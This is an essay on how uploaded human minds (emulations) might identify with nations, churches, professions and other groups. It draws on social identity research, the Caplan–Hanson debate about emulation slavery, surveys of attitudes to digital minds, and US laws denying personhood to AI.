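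So changing the body can affect which group a person identifies with, but does not determine it. Many of the young people in these studies got their implants as children, before they had much of an identity to lose, whereas Beata would have had 45 years to become Polish and Catholic. But an implant usually brings someone closer to a majority that welcomes her, while uploading would take Beata out of the majority, and her old groups might not take her back.

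### Who would still count her as a member

Beata can go on feeling Polish by herself, but only the state can issue her a passport. Article 34 of Poland's constitution gives citizenship to anyone born to Polish parents, and a citizen can lose it only by renouncing it. If the emulated Beata is the same person as the woman born in Kraków, the state cannot take her citizenship away. If she is a different person, she was not born to Polish parents and has no citizenship to lose. The constitution doesn't settle which she is, since its drafters in 1997 had no reason to consider the question.

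If the scan killed the original, a registrar would presumably issue a death certificate, and the emulation's passport would belong to someone legally dead. If the original survived, both would claim the same passport. Rothblatt (2025) considers how the law might accommodate several versions of one person on different substrates, but existing law gives an emulation little to rely on. Marinotti and Lubin (2021) examine how courts could deny legal personhood to uploaded minds that were as conscious and capable as living ones.

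A state could also recognise her only in part. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) contrasts legal identity with the fictional personhood that the law can extend to things that aren't people, such as companies. A company can own a flat and sue its neighbours, but it can't vote or have a nationality as a person can. If emulations were given the same legal status as companies, Beata could keep her savings but lose her nationality.

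IEET's *The Right to be Uploaded* is more hopeful, noting that people remain human in law when surgeons replace parts of their bodies, and that anyone rich enough to be uploaded "can also afford a squad of lawyers". That may be true of a billionaire, but Beata is a nurse, so a hospital or company probably paid for her scan, and the lawyers would work for them.

Most Catholic writing on the subject tends to disagree with her. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), which the Vatican published with Pope Leo XIV's approval, states that the soul "unifies and organises matter into a living body". It criticises the idea that self-awareness is information that people could transfer to something more durable than flesh. It accepts that people have always reshaped their identities by marrying, migrating or learning a new language, but it objects to treating the body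 as something a person could do without.

The Catholic Herald (2025) ties being the same person to having the same living body, citing the Council of Vienne of 1311–12. National Catholic Register's *CNA Explains* holds that digital immortality could at best yield "a copy of data about the deceased". On that view, an emulation of a baptised Catholic has never been baptised, even if it remembers seeing photographs of the baptism.

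None of this is a ruling on how a priest should treat an emulation. Žalec (2025), in *The Plausibility of Mind Uploading*, argues that nobody could reproduce a mind without its living body, but leaves open what uploading would mean for the sacraments and how many copies of a person could be the image of God. Malapi-Nelson (2018), in *Transhumanism and the Catholic Church*, thinks the Church might adapt the sacraments to radically changed recipients, on the grounds that Christ gave it the task of keeping them available. This is a minority view.

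An uploaded nurse could still show her profession through her daily work, but she would also need a licence. *Wpływ nowych regulacji prawnych na zasady wykonywania zawodu pielęgniarki*, an article on the Polish rules, explains that a practising nurse must belong to the nurses' professional chamber and may not work outside it. A law passed by the Sejm, Poland's parliament, gives the chamber the power to grant the right to practise. A nurse must also have full legal capacity, meaning that she can sign contracts and answer for what she does. If Polish law treated Beata as the hospital's software, she would have no legal capacity and therefore no licence, even if the chamber wanted to keep her. If the hospital ran six copies of her, somebody would have to decide whether one licence covered them all.

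Official refusal would not necessarily end Beata's attachment to being Polish. There was no Polish state between 1795 and 1918, yet millions of people still thought of themselves as Polish. Japan's hidden Christians kept their faith for more than two centuries without priests. But these people had families and neighbours who shared the identity and treated them as fellow members. If biological Poles stopped accepting Beata and only Polish emulations still did, she might feel as Polish as ever, but her Polish community would be made up entirely of emulations.

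### A ward, a Mass and a vote

Suppose Poland has so far left Beata's legal status unchanged, so she has kept her licence and her vote. She works the night shift on a surgical ward in a robot body, with another emulated nurse and two biological ones. One night the surgeon changes a patient's plan without telling any of them. The theory predicts that she will think of herself as a nurse, because she has done so for twenty years, all four nurses are annoyed about the same thing, and they are annoyed with a doctor.

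This could change without anyone on the ward becoming less friendly. If the chamber removed emulations from its register, the hospital might keep Beata on as equipment, and a biological nurse would have to sign for every dose she gave. The four nurses would still do the same work, but only the two biological ones could sign. Each signature would remind Beata that she was an emulation, and after a few months she might think of herself as one as readily as she thinks of herself as a nurse.

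On Sunday Beata goes to Mass. The meta-contrast ratio is little help here, because everyone in the church is Catholic and there are no outsiders to compare them with. But she has known the words since childhood, and she stands and kneels when everyone else does, so the theory would still predict that she thinks as a Catholic. If the priest has decided that an emulation can't receive communion, she stays in the pew when the others go up. Small children and some divorced and remarried parishioners stay behind too, so she might not feel singled out. If the parish had thirty emulations and they all stayed seated together, she would be much more likely to think of herself as one of them.

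The following month Poland votes on whether emulations should keep their citizenship. Here the theory predicts that Beata will identify mainly as an emulation, because the question divides people by substrate, nearly all emulations want the same answer, and all of them could lose their citizenship. She might well say "we" to an emulated accountant from Gdańsk whom she has never met, but she would be doing so in order to stay Polish. If the vote were about religious teaching in schools, she would probably vote as a Catholic, and the accountant might vote the other way.

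Social identity theory does not clearly predict how an uploaded Catholic would respond if the bishops campaigned against citizenship for emulations. The category "emulation" would fit the situation, but she has been a Catholic all her life, and the theory has no rule for weighing that fit against her lifelong attachment. She might vote against the bishops and still go to Mass, as biological Catholics often do.

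## How artificial minds change the comparison between emulations and biological humans

So far, the emulated Beata has mostly had biological humans to compare herself with. But AI is so far ahead of brain emulation that the first emulations would almost certainly wake up in a world full of artificial minds.

If artificial minds also exist, people could group emulations with biological humans, because both remember parents and schooldays, or with artificial minds, because both run on chips and stop when the power fails. The first grouping keeps the category "human" and contrasts it with artificial minds, while the second contrasts "digital" minds with biological life.

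### The council admits artificial minds

At the town council's Tuesday meeting, the three emulations scored 7, 8 and 7 on manner of living, and the three biological humans scored 3, 4 and 3. The category "emulation" had a meta-contrast ratio of 6. The category "human" had no ratio because it included everyone in the room.

Suppose the council admits three artificial minds, which score 18, 19 and 20. The six humans now differ from the artificial minds by an average of 13.67 and from one another by an average of 2.67, so the ratio for the category "human" is about 5.1. Someone watching could now use that category to make sense of the meeting, which was impossible before.

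Artificial minds make "human" a usable category but not the best one, because "emulation" also fits better than it did. The emulations differ from the biological humans by 4 and from the artificial minds by 11.67, an average of 7.83. They still differ from one another by only 0.67, so the ratio of their average difference from the other groups to their difference from one another nearly doubles, to 11.75.

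A council often has to split into two camps, though, and a split makes sense only if the people on each side have something in common, so we should look at both sides' ratios:

| How the nine members divide | Ratio for one side | Ratio for the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Humans against artificial minds | 5.1 | 10.25 |
| Digital minds against biological humans | 1.33 | 14.75 |
| Emulations against everyone else | 11.75 | 0.80 |

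"Everyone else" is a poor category because it groups biological humans with artificial minds, the two least similar kinds of member. "Digital," which groups emulations with artificial minds, is barely better than no category. If the nine members had to split into two groups over how people live, the emulations would side with the biological humans.

A different subject could reverse this. Suppose the council discusses whether the mayor may shut down data centres in an emergency, and we score how much of each member's life would stop in a shutdown. The emulations and the artificial minds both score 18, 19 and 20, and the biological humans score 2, 3 and 4. "Digital" then has a ratio of 15 and "human" has a ratio of 0.83. If the subject were family memories, the emulations and the biological humans might both score 18, 19 and 20, and the artificial minds might score 2, 3 and 4. The ratio would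 then be 15 for "human" and 0.83 for "digital".

### Whether a third group softens the conflict

The minimal-group experiments divided people into two groups, which may have encouraged them to compete. In *The minimal group paradigm*, Hartstone and Augoustinos (1995) found that people favoured their own group when there were two groups, but showed no significant favouritism when there were three. They suggested that having two groups makes people think in terms of "us versus them", and that a third group makes this contrast less obvious.

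A world with emulations, biological humans and artificial minds might therefore be less prone to rivalry than one with only emulations and biological humans. However, Hartstone and Augoustinos called their study preliminary, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that people had no bias. They also pointed out that real people often discriminate against several groups at once. Three groups can also easily become two sides. If the emulations and the artificial minds both oppose the mayor's emergency powers, the council divides into "us versus them" for as long as the argument lasts.

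### Whether robots make people feel more human

A common outsider might also bring people together. In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) predicted that thinking about robot workers would make people less prejudiced towards other human groups, because the differences between humans look small next to the difference between a human and a robot. They ran six studies with 3,312 people and concluded that robots do reduce prejudice, by making people feel closer to humanity as a whole.

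The effects are small, and some of the evidence is weak. In the first study, a survey of 181 people, those who were more anxious about robots were less prejudiced towards human groups. In the second, people read either an article about robots taking over human jobs or one about how this was largely a myth. Of the 323 who passed the attention checks, those who read about robots taking jobs named an average of 0.38 out of four groups they would refuse to live near, compared with 0.59 among those who read the other article. They were also less anxious about those groups and less hostile to immigrants. Each difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

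Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. The figures here were 4.8% for neighbours, 4.4% for anxiety and 9% for hostility to immigrants, so two results only just passed and one failed. No participants read a neutral article, so we can't tell whether one article reduced prejudice or the other increased it.

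The next two studies were larger, and the researchers registered their predictions in advance. In one, 599 people rated members of other groups from 1 to 100 in roles such as a doctor or a spouse for their child. Half of them also rated a humanoid robot for the same roles, and they rated the human groups nearly 8 points higher than the other half did. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But people may have rated immigrants, for example, higher only in comparison with the robot, without feeling any differently about them.

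In the other study, 729 people acted as treasurer of an imaginary community and divided bonuses among workers shown in photographs. When all the workers were human, participants gave Black workers an average of $4.67 less than white workers. When some of the workers were robots, the gap was $1.29. The gap between Asian and white workers also shrank, but not significantly.

The last two studies tested whether a sense of common humanity explained the effect. People who wrote a short essay about robot workers identified with about one more human group than people who wrote about their breakfast or something that had made them anxious, but overall they were no less prejudiced. The researchers suspected that their new measure of common humanity had distracted people. They used a simpler one in the final study, with 607 people, and the drop in prejudice returned. However, the researchers had asked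 the robot group to consider how they might feel about other humans as robots became more common, which could have suggested the expected answer.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, and the results of related research are mixed. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies by Baobao Zhang in which learning about the threat of automation did not change people's views on immigration or trade. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) found across 12 studies with 31,581 people that those who worried more about automation were more negative about immigrants. APS's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears* describes one of these studies, an experiment in which people choosing whom to lay off picked a larger share of immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was restructuring.

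Even Jackson and colleagues found, in data from 37 nations, that prejudice had risen more in countries that automated faster, and that unemployment explained part of the rise. They suggest that people unite when they see robots as a rival group, but compete with one another when they see automation as an economic change, like self-checkout tills. An artificial mind with a seat on the council would look more like a member of a rival group, while one that replaced two clerks by doing the council's accounts might just look like an economic change.

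*AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* covers technology closer to artificial minds than to factory robots. Among 806 adults in China, those with more hands-on understanding of AI identified more with all of humanity, relative to how much they identified with the Chinese (a correlation of 0.30). Simply using AI products did not have the same link, perhaps because people need some idea of how AI works before they see it as a different kind of mind. These were surveys, so the link may instead exist because people who already felt close to humanity were more interested in AI.

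None of this research included emulations, and Jackson and colleagues' explanation for their results might not extend to them. They reason that Christians and Muslims have different beliefs but are both flesh and blood, and that people of different ethnicities may eat different foods but all eat. An emulation is not flesh and blood and may not eat. If artificial minds make biological people feel closer by reminding them that they all have bodies, a Christian and a Muslim could feel closer to each other but more distant from an emulation of either one.

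### When machines seem human

Artificial minds may also change what people think a human is. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 240 Chinese participants. Some read that robots such as ChatGPT had become very good at things like planning and communicating, others read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner were still poor at them, and a third group read nothing. Everyone then rated seven of these abilities from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 among those who read about capable robots, 5.01 among those who read nothing and 5.20 among those who read about less capable ones.

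Two further experiments, with 680 people, found the same pattern and no change in how essential people thought feelings were. The researchers concluded that people care less about an ability once machines share it, because they want humans to remain distinct. The scale makes this hard to prove, because someone who has just learned that robots plan well might say that planning matters a lot to robots without thinking it matters less to humans.

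Stanford GSB describes an American study in which Santoro and Monin gave about 800 people an article about either the AI revolution or trees. Those who had read about AI rated personality, morality and relationships as more essential to being human than those who had read about trees did.

That would help emulations. Beata's emulation has a personality, a conscience and a daughter. But people could also define being human by having a biological body. Xu and colleagues quote a remark that "machines only have a chip-core, and humans have a heart", and by that standard she is a machine. Santoro and Monin, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), ask what people will think it means to be human as AI gains more human traits. If artificial minds come to seem as moral and affectionate as people, biological humans who want to remain distinct may have little except their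 bodies to set them apart.

They could also point to the past, since an emulation remembers being a child in a family, and no improvement in AI will give an artificial mind a human childhood. A definition of "human" based on where a mind came from would therefore include emulations and exclude artificial minds, however alike the two became in other ways.

Humanlike machines may also lower people's opinion of one another. In *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024), 195 people watched a video of a robot either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind, and they were more willing to support proposals such as replacing factory workers' meals with shakes or housing them in tiny capsule rooms. Their support averaged 3.04 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.64 for those who saw parkour. Kim and McGill argue that people see a humanlike robot as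 having some mind, but less than a person has, so coming to think of robots and people as similar lowers their view of people towards their view of robots.

In a second experiment, with 451 people, some participants also read that the robot could see X-rays, ultraviolet and infrared. Among them, the effect reversed, and those who saw the robot dance attributed more humanity to other people than those who saw it do parkour. Reading about plainly inhuman abilities seems to have reminded them that a robot is a different kind of thing from a person.

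Suppose the council's artificial minds were more human, with robot bodies, homes and friends, and scored 9, 10 and 11 on manner of living instead of 18, 19 and 20. The ratio for "human" would drop from 5.1 to 1.75, and the ratio for "digital" would rise from 1.33 to 2.67. The emulations would not have changed, but they would now fit better with the artificial minds than with the biological humans.

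### Which way emulations would go

Emulations might classify themselves differently from how biological humans classify them. A newly woken emulation would have her original's memories of using AI, perhaps to translate a form or check a drug dose. She would naturally see herself as human, and unless her original thought of AI systems as companions, she would probably find it strange, and perhaps insulting, to be classed with them.

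This could change depending on whom she works with. A fast emulation could work at her own pace with artificial minds, but not with her biological sister. *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams* reports experiments in which people joined arbitrary teams that included robots. They felt more empathy for teammates than for opponents, and the bias was as strong towards robots as towards humans. These were short games, but they suggest that an emulation could come to side with artificial colleagues after a few subjective years of working with them, even if she never decided that she was an AI.

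Biological humans might have less reason than emulations to think about the difference between emulations and artificial minds. Most would meet both through a screen or a robot body, and a hospital might buy both from the same company. Governments would already have laws about AI when the first emulation woke up, and an official who had to deal with her quickly might apply those laws to her. She would then share a legal position with artificial minds, whatever she thought of them.

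Fear of artificial minds could also bring biological humans and emulations together on unequal terms. PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity people seek comfort* reports three experiments in which people who felt threatened by robots tended to favour more hierarchical and unequal societies, though less so if they thought society could manage robots well. A frightened public might welcome emulations as allies against artificial minds, since emulations understand computers from the inside and still care about their families. It might also want emulations to take orders from biological humans and submit to weekly software checks in case they had changed sides.

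## Whether biological humans would treat emulations as human

The public might welcome emulations as allies against artificial minds and still not think of them as people. The economist Bryan Caplan argued about this with his George Mason University colleague Robin Hanson in July 2016, soon after Hanson published *The Age of Em*. Caplan predicted that a large majority of emulations would be slaves in practice, while Hanson thought slavery would be rare.

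### The argument over slavery

Caplan argues that human empathy exists mainly to help humans cooperate, so we feel a little of it for other mammals and not much for anything else. He concludes that most people would not see emulations as human, and that the law would follow public opinion. Biological humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. With no law or moral feeling to restrain them, owners would do whatever was most profitable.

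Caplan thinks an owner's only selfish reason to treat a worker well is that he doesn't know how much she can do, and that copying her would remove that reason. The owner could make a few dozen copies, threaten them with death unless they excelled, and see what they achieved. He could then demand as much from every other copy and punish those who fell short. Caplan also expects owners to choose docile people to copy, because frightening a slave who resists costs money.

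Hanson took Caplan to mean that people would treat emulations about as harshly as they treat other mammals. Caplan replied that he expected worse, "closer to the way we treat videogame characters". His evidence was episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which people lose all feeling for someone once they learn he is a machine. A commenter objected that fiction is very weak evidence, and said he had read a story in which a character feels terrible guilt for hurting a robot. Caplan also doubts that emulations would be conscious. If he is right, the future he predicts would be good, since biological humans would be rich and emulations would not suffer.

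Hanson answers this question most directly in *Caplan Debate Status*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He argues that the first scans would destroy the brain, so either the first people scanned would believe that emulations are human and expect good treatment, or somebody would kill them against their will. This is a good reason to think that some people would see emulations as human from the start. It is a weaker reason to think that emulations would be safe, because a dying patient might accept poor odds, and a volunteer's confidence doesn't bind whoever later gets her file.

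In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson writes that slave owners used total control, enforced by pain, mostly for work like picking cotton or rowing a galley. Slaves with complicated jobs more often had some discretion and could keep part of what they earned, because their owners needed them to be careful and creative. Hanson expects most emulations to have complicated jobs. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, he adds that owners would value docility so highly only if emulations rebelled often and at great cost, and in that case free workers would be more profitable.

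Low wages would also make slaves less profitable. Suppose the hardware for one emulation costs $100 a day, and copying has pushed the value of her work down to $101. An owner who pays her nothing gains a dollar a day. If fear makes her work 2% worse, she brings in $98.98 and he loses money. But in the first years, when emulations were still scarce, she might bring in $500 a day. Even working 2% worse, she would earn her owner $390 a day that a free worker would have kept. Slavery would therefore be most profitable at the beginning, while governments were still deciding what emulations were.

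Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, argued that a biological owner who checked once a day on workers running a thousand times faster than he does would leave them alone for what they experience as about three years at a time. The owner would therefore need emulated managers, and McCluskey expects them to feel for emulated workers just as human managers feel for human ones.

Hanson concedes that he can't promise attitudes to slavery will stay as they are, and that if even one productive emulation became a slave, her copies could fill every job where slavery was profitable. Earlier slave owners, by contrast, had to capture or raise each slave. A country where 95% of people regarded emulations as human could still have millions of emulated slaves if the law let the other 5% own them.

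### What people say about copies of human brains

Researchers can partly check Caplan's claim about sympathy. The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In 2023 it asked 1,169 American adults how much moral concern they felt for 11 types of AI. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that exact digital copies of human brains received the most concern, with an average of 3.43 out of 5.

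The same people also judged how connected each type of AI was to humans. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) found no significant difference between copies of human brains and language algorithms, personal assistants or video game characters. Caplan's comparison with video games was therefore wrong about concern, since people cared significantly more about the brain copies, but roughly right about connection. In the terms of social identity theory, people can care about someone without seeing them as part of their ingroup.

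The survey's wording may have contributed to this, because it counted brain copies as a type of AI and listed them with cleaning and factory robots. Self-categorization theory predicts that the answers would have been different if the list had included an identical twin and a man with a cochlear implant.

Many researchers studying attitudes to digital minds recruit participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, gave the AIMS questions to 1,510 people from Prolific and to a nationally representative sample of 1,099. Average moral concern for AI was 2.51 in the Prolific group and 2.94 in the representative sample. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI explained very little of the gap. Some published studies may therefore make the public look less sympathetic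 than it is.

People are more sceptical when researchers ask about consciousness. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports experiments in which 3,455 people imagined meeting future AI systems indistinguishable from humans in looks, behaviour and function. On average, they rated such a system about as conscious as an ant and far less conscious than a chimpanzee. Ratings rose when the system was an exact digital copy of a human brain, when it had a physical body, when experts vouched for it, and when the participant formed an emotional bond with it. They rose most when the AI had gradually changed from a human into a machine and kept its memories.

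This suggests that how an emulation came to exist could affect how people saw her. If surgeons replaced a woman's neurons with chips over ten years while she lived at home, there would be no particular day when her neighbours would stop thinking of her as a person. An emulation who woke up in a data centre the week after her original's funeral would be harder to accept, even if the two minds were identical.

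Participants also disagreed widely. Many rated the more advanced systems very low and many others rated them very high, so the view that emulations are ant-like may be less common than one would expect from the average.

Appearance and behaviour would probably matter a lot. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, showed 1,163 people descriptions of AIs that varied in 11 features and asked how wrong it would be to harm them. Every feature made harming the AI seem more wrong. A human-like body and good behaviour towards others, such as showing emotion and cooperating, had the largest effects. Beata, the emulated nurse from Kraków, would benefit from both, because she has a robot body and comforts patients for a living. An emulated accountant who lived in virtual reality and sent her clients spreadsheets would get much less public sympathy,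 even though she had the same kind of mind.

### Doubt about consciousness, and substratism

Someone who thinks that an emulation feels nothing, as Caplan does, may be mistaken about the facts without being prejudiced. Substratism means giving a mind less moral weight because it is not biological. A pure substratist would do this no matter how much evidence there was that the mind could suffer.

*Substratism*, by Ali Ladak, Janet Pauketat and colleagues, reports five preregistered studies with 2,129 people and develops an eight-statement scale to measure prejudice based on what a being is made of. Scores varied widely and predicted whether people put humans and animals ahead of AIs in moral dilemmas and charity donations, and whether they chose to read about a charity for AI rights. The scores had little or no correlation with other prejudices, so we couldn't predict how someone would treat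 emulations from how they treat immigrants.

*Word* (O'Toole, 2026), a note on the history of the term, quotes the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's summary of the paper. According to her, the researchers asked people to imagine exact digital copies of humans with the same memories and the same capacity for pain, and people forced to choose preferred to protect one biological human over about 1,000 digital ones. They made the same choice between biological and digital pigs. If this second-hand figure is right, it is hard to reconcile with the fairly warm answers in the AIMS survey, though it is easy to express concern for a digital mind when no biological person has to give something up for it.

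In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported six experiments on what they call anti-robot speciesism. They described robots that were indistinguishable from humans in body and mind, and participants still denied that the robots had human-like capacities, partly because the robots weren't biological and partly because people wanted to avoid feeling bad about using them for unpleasant jobs. The second reason suggests that working alongside emulations might not be enough to win people over, since a company that depended on unpaid emulations would have a motive to doubt that they minded.

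In both sets of studies, participants read that a robot's mind is exactly like a person's, but they may not believe it. A participant who values the robot less may be a substratist, or may think the description is impossible. The difference matters for emulations, because good evidence that they could feel would persuade the doubters but not the substratists.

Doubt about whether emulations can feel probably explains a fair amount of people's reluctance to treat them as human. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI that could feel, govern itself, do both or do neither. Reading that it could feel raised moral consideration for AI more than reading that it could govern itself. Reading that it could govern itself made AI seem more threatening. An emulation would have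 both abilities, so people might respond differently depending on whether they saw her grieving for her father or running for mayor.

People who like or know science fiction seem more sympathetic to artificial minds and uploading. Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, surveyed 300 Americans and found that being a science fiction fan and having low substratism were among the strongest predictors of moral consideration for AIs. Michael Laakasuo and colleagues, who published several studies of attitudes to uploading in 2018, found that people who knew science fiction well approved of uploading more. Those who cared strongly about purity, or were easily disgusted by sexual matters, condemned it more. These results partly support Caplan's claim that Hanson's ideas seemed weird to people outside "the sci-fi and futurist communities".

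### Being less than fully human

Psychologists have also studied how people deny one another's humanity. In the early 2000s, the Belgian psychologist Jacques-Philippe Leyens and his colleagues proposed that people do this subtly, by assuming that outsiders have fewer of the emotions that only humans are supposed to have, such as nostalgia, pride and shame. They called this infrahumanization. People may still accept that outsiders feel emotions that animals share, such as fear and joy. Nour Kteily and his colleagues study open dehumanization, in which people say outright that a group is less than human. In one measure, they ask people to place groups on a drawing that runs from an ape-like ancestor to a modern human. *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* (Brennan, Enock and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Kteily and Emile Bruneau in which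 Americans who rated Arabs as less than human were also more hostile to Arab immigration.

Neither kind fits emulations well, because both compare people with animals. The psychologist Nick Haslam argued in 2006 that people can also see others as machines, meaning cold, rigid and interchangeable. Pauketat and Anthis note that people readily accept that an AI can solve problems but usually deny that it can feel. If people thought of emulations the same way, they might trust Beata to calculate a dose but not believe that she was afraid of the dark. Copying would make the stereotype worse, because six copies of her might work on the same ward and seem interchangeable.

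One influential idea is that people dehumanize those their own side has harmed so that they feel less guilty. Emanuele Castano and Roger Giner-Sorolla tested this with a story in which humans either had or had not killed many aliens. People who read that humans were responsible thought the aliens felt uniquely human emotions less. If this happened with emulations, a society that had mistreated them would find it easier to continue.

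Brennan and colleagues doubt that people commonly see those harmed by their own group as less human. In three studies, British participants read about people in Lagos or about garment workers. Some read that people like themselves were responsible for harming them, through climate change or bad working conditions. Others read that someone else was responsible, and a third group read nothing about harm. Those who felt responsible did not attribute fewer uniquely human emotions to the victims. Whoever was to blame, participants who read about the harm thought the victims felt more negative emotions, and this was as true of shame as of fear. Brennan and colleagues also note that the earlier studies used small samples, often of psychology students, and that some of their key results were not statistically significant.

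This is mildly encouraging, but no participant doubted that people in Lagos are human. The aliens are closer to emulations, since a reader could sincerely wonder whether an alien feels shame, but the evidence for that result is weaker. Brennan and colleagues also describe a different objection to the whole approach, which is that people often hurt others for faults only a human can have, such as treachery. A biological accountant who lost her job to an emulation may hate him as a thief, which she could do only if she thought he had a mind.

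### Laws that deny personhood to AI

Public opinion might not settle whether emulations are treated as human, because some legislatures have already acted on the similar question of whether AI can be a legal person. In 2022, Idaho barred the state from granting personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects or parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, plants, rivers or the weather, among other things. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 goes further, declaring that AI systems are not sentient and barring them from marrying, owning property or running a company.

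These legislators were thinking of chatbots and, in some cases, of lawsuits on behalf of rivers. Whether their wording also covers emulations depends on the definitions. The Ohio bill defines AI as software or machines that can simulate human-like cognitive functions and that produce outputs by computation. Emulations fit that definition, so under the bill a woman who had herself uploaded as she was dying could not remain married to her husband.

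The shorter laws leave more room for argument. Suppose an emulated nurse in Boise sued her employer for wages. Her lawyer could say that her intelligence isn't artificial, because she acquired it at a nursing school and on hospital wards. The employer's lawyer could say that she is software, and that even the researchers who study public sympathy for digital minds list brain copies as a type of AI. Her lawyer might then reply that Idaho forbids the state to grant personhood, and that she isn't asking for a grant because she has been a person since she was born in Boise in 1990. That argument would be harder to make in Utah, where the government is also forbidden to recognise an AI's personhood, so she would have to convince the court that she wasn't an AI.

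Philosophers would disagree about whether she is the same person as the woman born in 1990. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, about 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that someone who replaced her brain with a digital emulation would die, and about 27% that she would survive. But a philosopher who thinks the original has died can still think the emulation is a new person, with as much right to be paid for her work as anyone else. A judge could take the same view, and would then have to decide what a person with no birth certificate, parents or nationality is entitled to.

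### Who would be most likely to refuse

Relatives would probably be the least likely to deny that an emulation is human. They would have the emotional bond that raised ratings in the experiments, and they could check the emulation's memories against their own. No researcher has studied the family of an emulated person, though, and families would surely differ. A widower might take his wife's emulation home or regard it as an insult to her. If the original person were still alive, her mother might see the emulation as an interactive recording, since she would already have her daughter.

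The wider public would probably split, with more people willing to protect emulations from cruelty than to call them human. At first, people who call them human would probably be a minority in most countries, but that minority would probably grow if scientists said emulations were conscious.

Courts and government offices are the most likely to refuse to treat emulations as human, at least at first. They already have rules about AI and have none about emulations. To sue, the nurse in Boise would have to already be a legal person or find one who could sue on her behalf, while her employer would only have to wait. Her family's acceptance would not let her keep her wages, leave her job or refuse deletion. Sympathetic voters could change the law, but Idaho's legislature usually meets only from January until early April. If she ran at a thousand times human speed and just missed a session, she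 would wait about 750 subjective years for the next one.

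## What being denied human status does to a group's identity

An emulated nurse who must wait centuries for a chance to claim her wages has good reason to be angry with the legislature, but that anger doesn't necessarily make her loyal to other emulations. Such loyalty develops in several steps. Institutions refuse to treat emulations as human. Emulations conclude that the refusal applies to emulations in general, not just to one nurse with a bad employer. They then identify more with other emulations and less with humanity.

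Some refusal to recognize emulations as human is likely, at least from courts and government offices, but the steps that follow it are less certain. An emulation can also grow closer to other emulations without drifting away from humanity, because a person can become fonder of a small group without giving up the larger one around it.

### Deciding that prejudice is to blame

Branscombe, Schmitt and Harvey (1999), in *Perceiving Pervasive Discrimination Among African Americans*, point out that members of devalued groups consistently underestimate how often they face prejudice, perhaps because it is painful to see themselves as victims. Most refusals are also ambiguous. For example, a woman who doesn't get a flat seldom knows who got it or why.

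Emulations could sometimes find out whether they were rejected for being emulations. Suppose Beata's original is still alive, and the two apply to the same landlord a day apart, with the same work history and manners. If he rejects Beata and accepts her original, little besides substrate could explain it. Their applications would be an accidental version of a test social scientists use to detect discrimination, in which they send landlords pairs of applications that differ in one detail.

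Beata would still have to decide whether the landlord was typical. Branscombe and her colleagues distinguish an encounter with a lone bigot from prejudice that the victim expects to meet repeatedly. They cite a finding by Robert Abelson and others that people respond as individuals when discrimination seems to come from isolated people, and more collectively when it comes from many members of the other group. A discriminatory law would count as coming from many people, since a majority of legislators has to vote for it.

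People denied human status may even be relieved to realise that the denial applies to their whole group. Bourguignon, Seron and colleagues surveyed African immigrants in one study and women in another. People who felt they had personally suffered discrimination had lower self-esteem, but those who thought their group suffered it had higher self-esteem. The researchers suggest that people feel less alone when they see others in the same position.

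Someone who thinks the refusal is fair may react differently. Jennifer Crocker and colleagues found in 1993 that when an attractive man rejected overweight women, the women blamed their weight and felt worse than women of average weight did. They seem to have thought the rejection was fair. The emulated Beata might react this way to a priest who refused her communion, if she had inherited her original's belief that a machine can't have a soul.

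An emulation denied human status might misread, or reasonably dispute, which group the refusal is about. Idaho's law against AI personhood, for instance, does not mention emulations. An emulation in Idaho could conclude that the state denies personhood to all software, and feel closer to artificial minds. She could equally conclude that the state had put her in the wrong category, and other emulations would be the most likely to share that complaint.

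### The rejection-identification model

Branscombe, Schmitt and Harvey proposed that rejection by a more powerful group hurts a group's members directly, but also pushes them towards their own group, where finding acceptance makes them feel better. They called this the rejection-identification model.

They tested it with questionnaires from 139 African Americans. About half were students in an introductory psychology course, and the others were recruited through a Black student union, local churches and similar organisations. Participants read about ten situations and estimated, from 0% to 100%, how far each would be due to racial prejudice. The average estimate was 82% for an estate agent showing them homes only in exclusively Black areas, and 47% for a boss telling them they were doing worse than their colleagues. Participants also rated how far they felt their race had deprived them of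 opportunities in the past. Other questions measured their attachment to their ethnic group, hostility towards white people, and well-being.

The researchers used structural equation modelling, which estimates several influences at once and can separate a harmful effect from an opposing helpful one. Every influence they predicted was significant and in the expected direction. The comfort of belonging did not make up for the pain of rejection. With both effects counted, someone one standard deviation above average in perceiving prejudice was 0.26 standard deviations below average in personal well-being.

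The simple correlations are less impressive for the step that matters most here:

| | Identification with own ethnic group | Hostility towards white people |
|---|---|---|
| Blames prejudice for the ten imagined setbacks | 0.09 | 0.43 |
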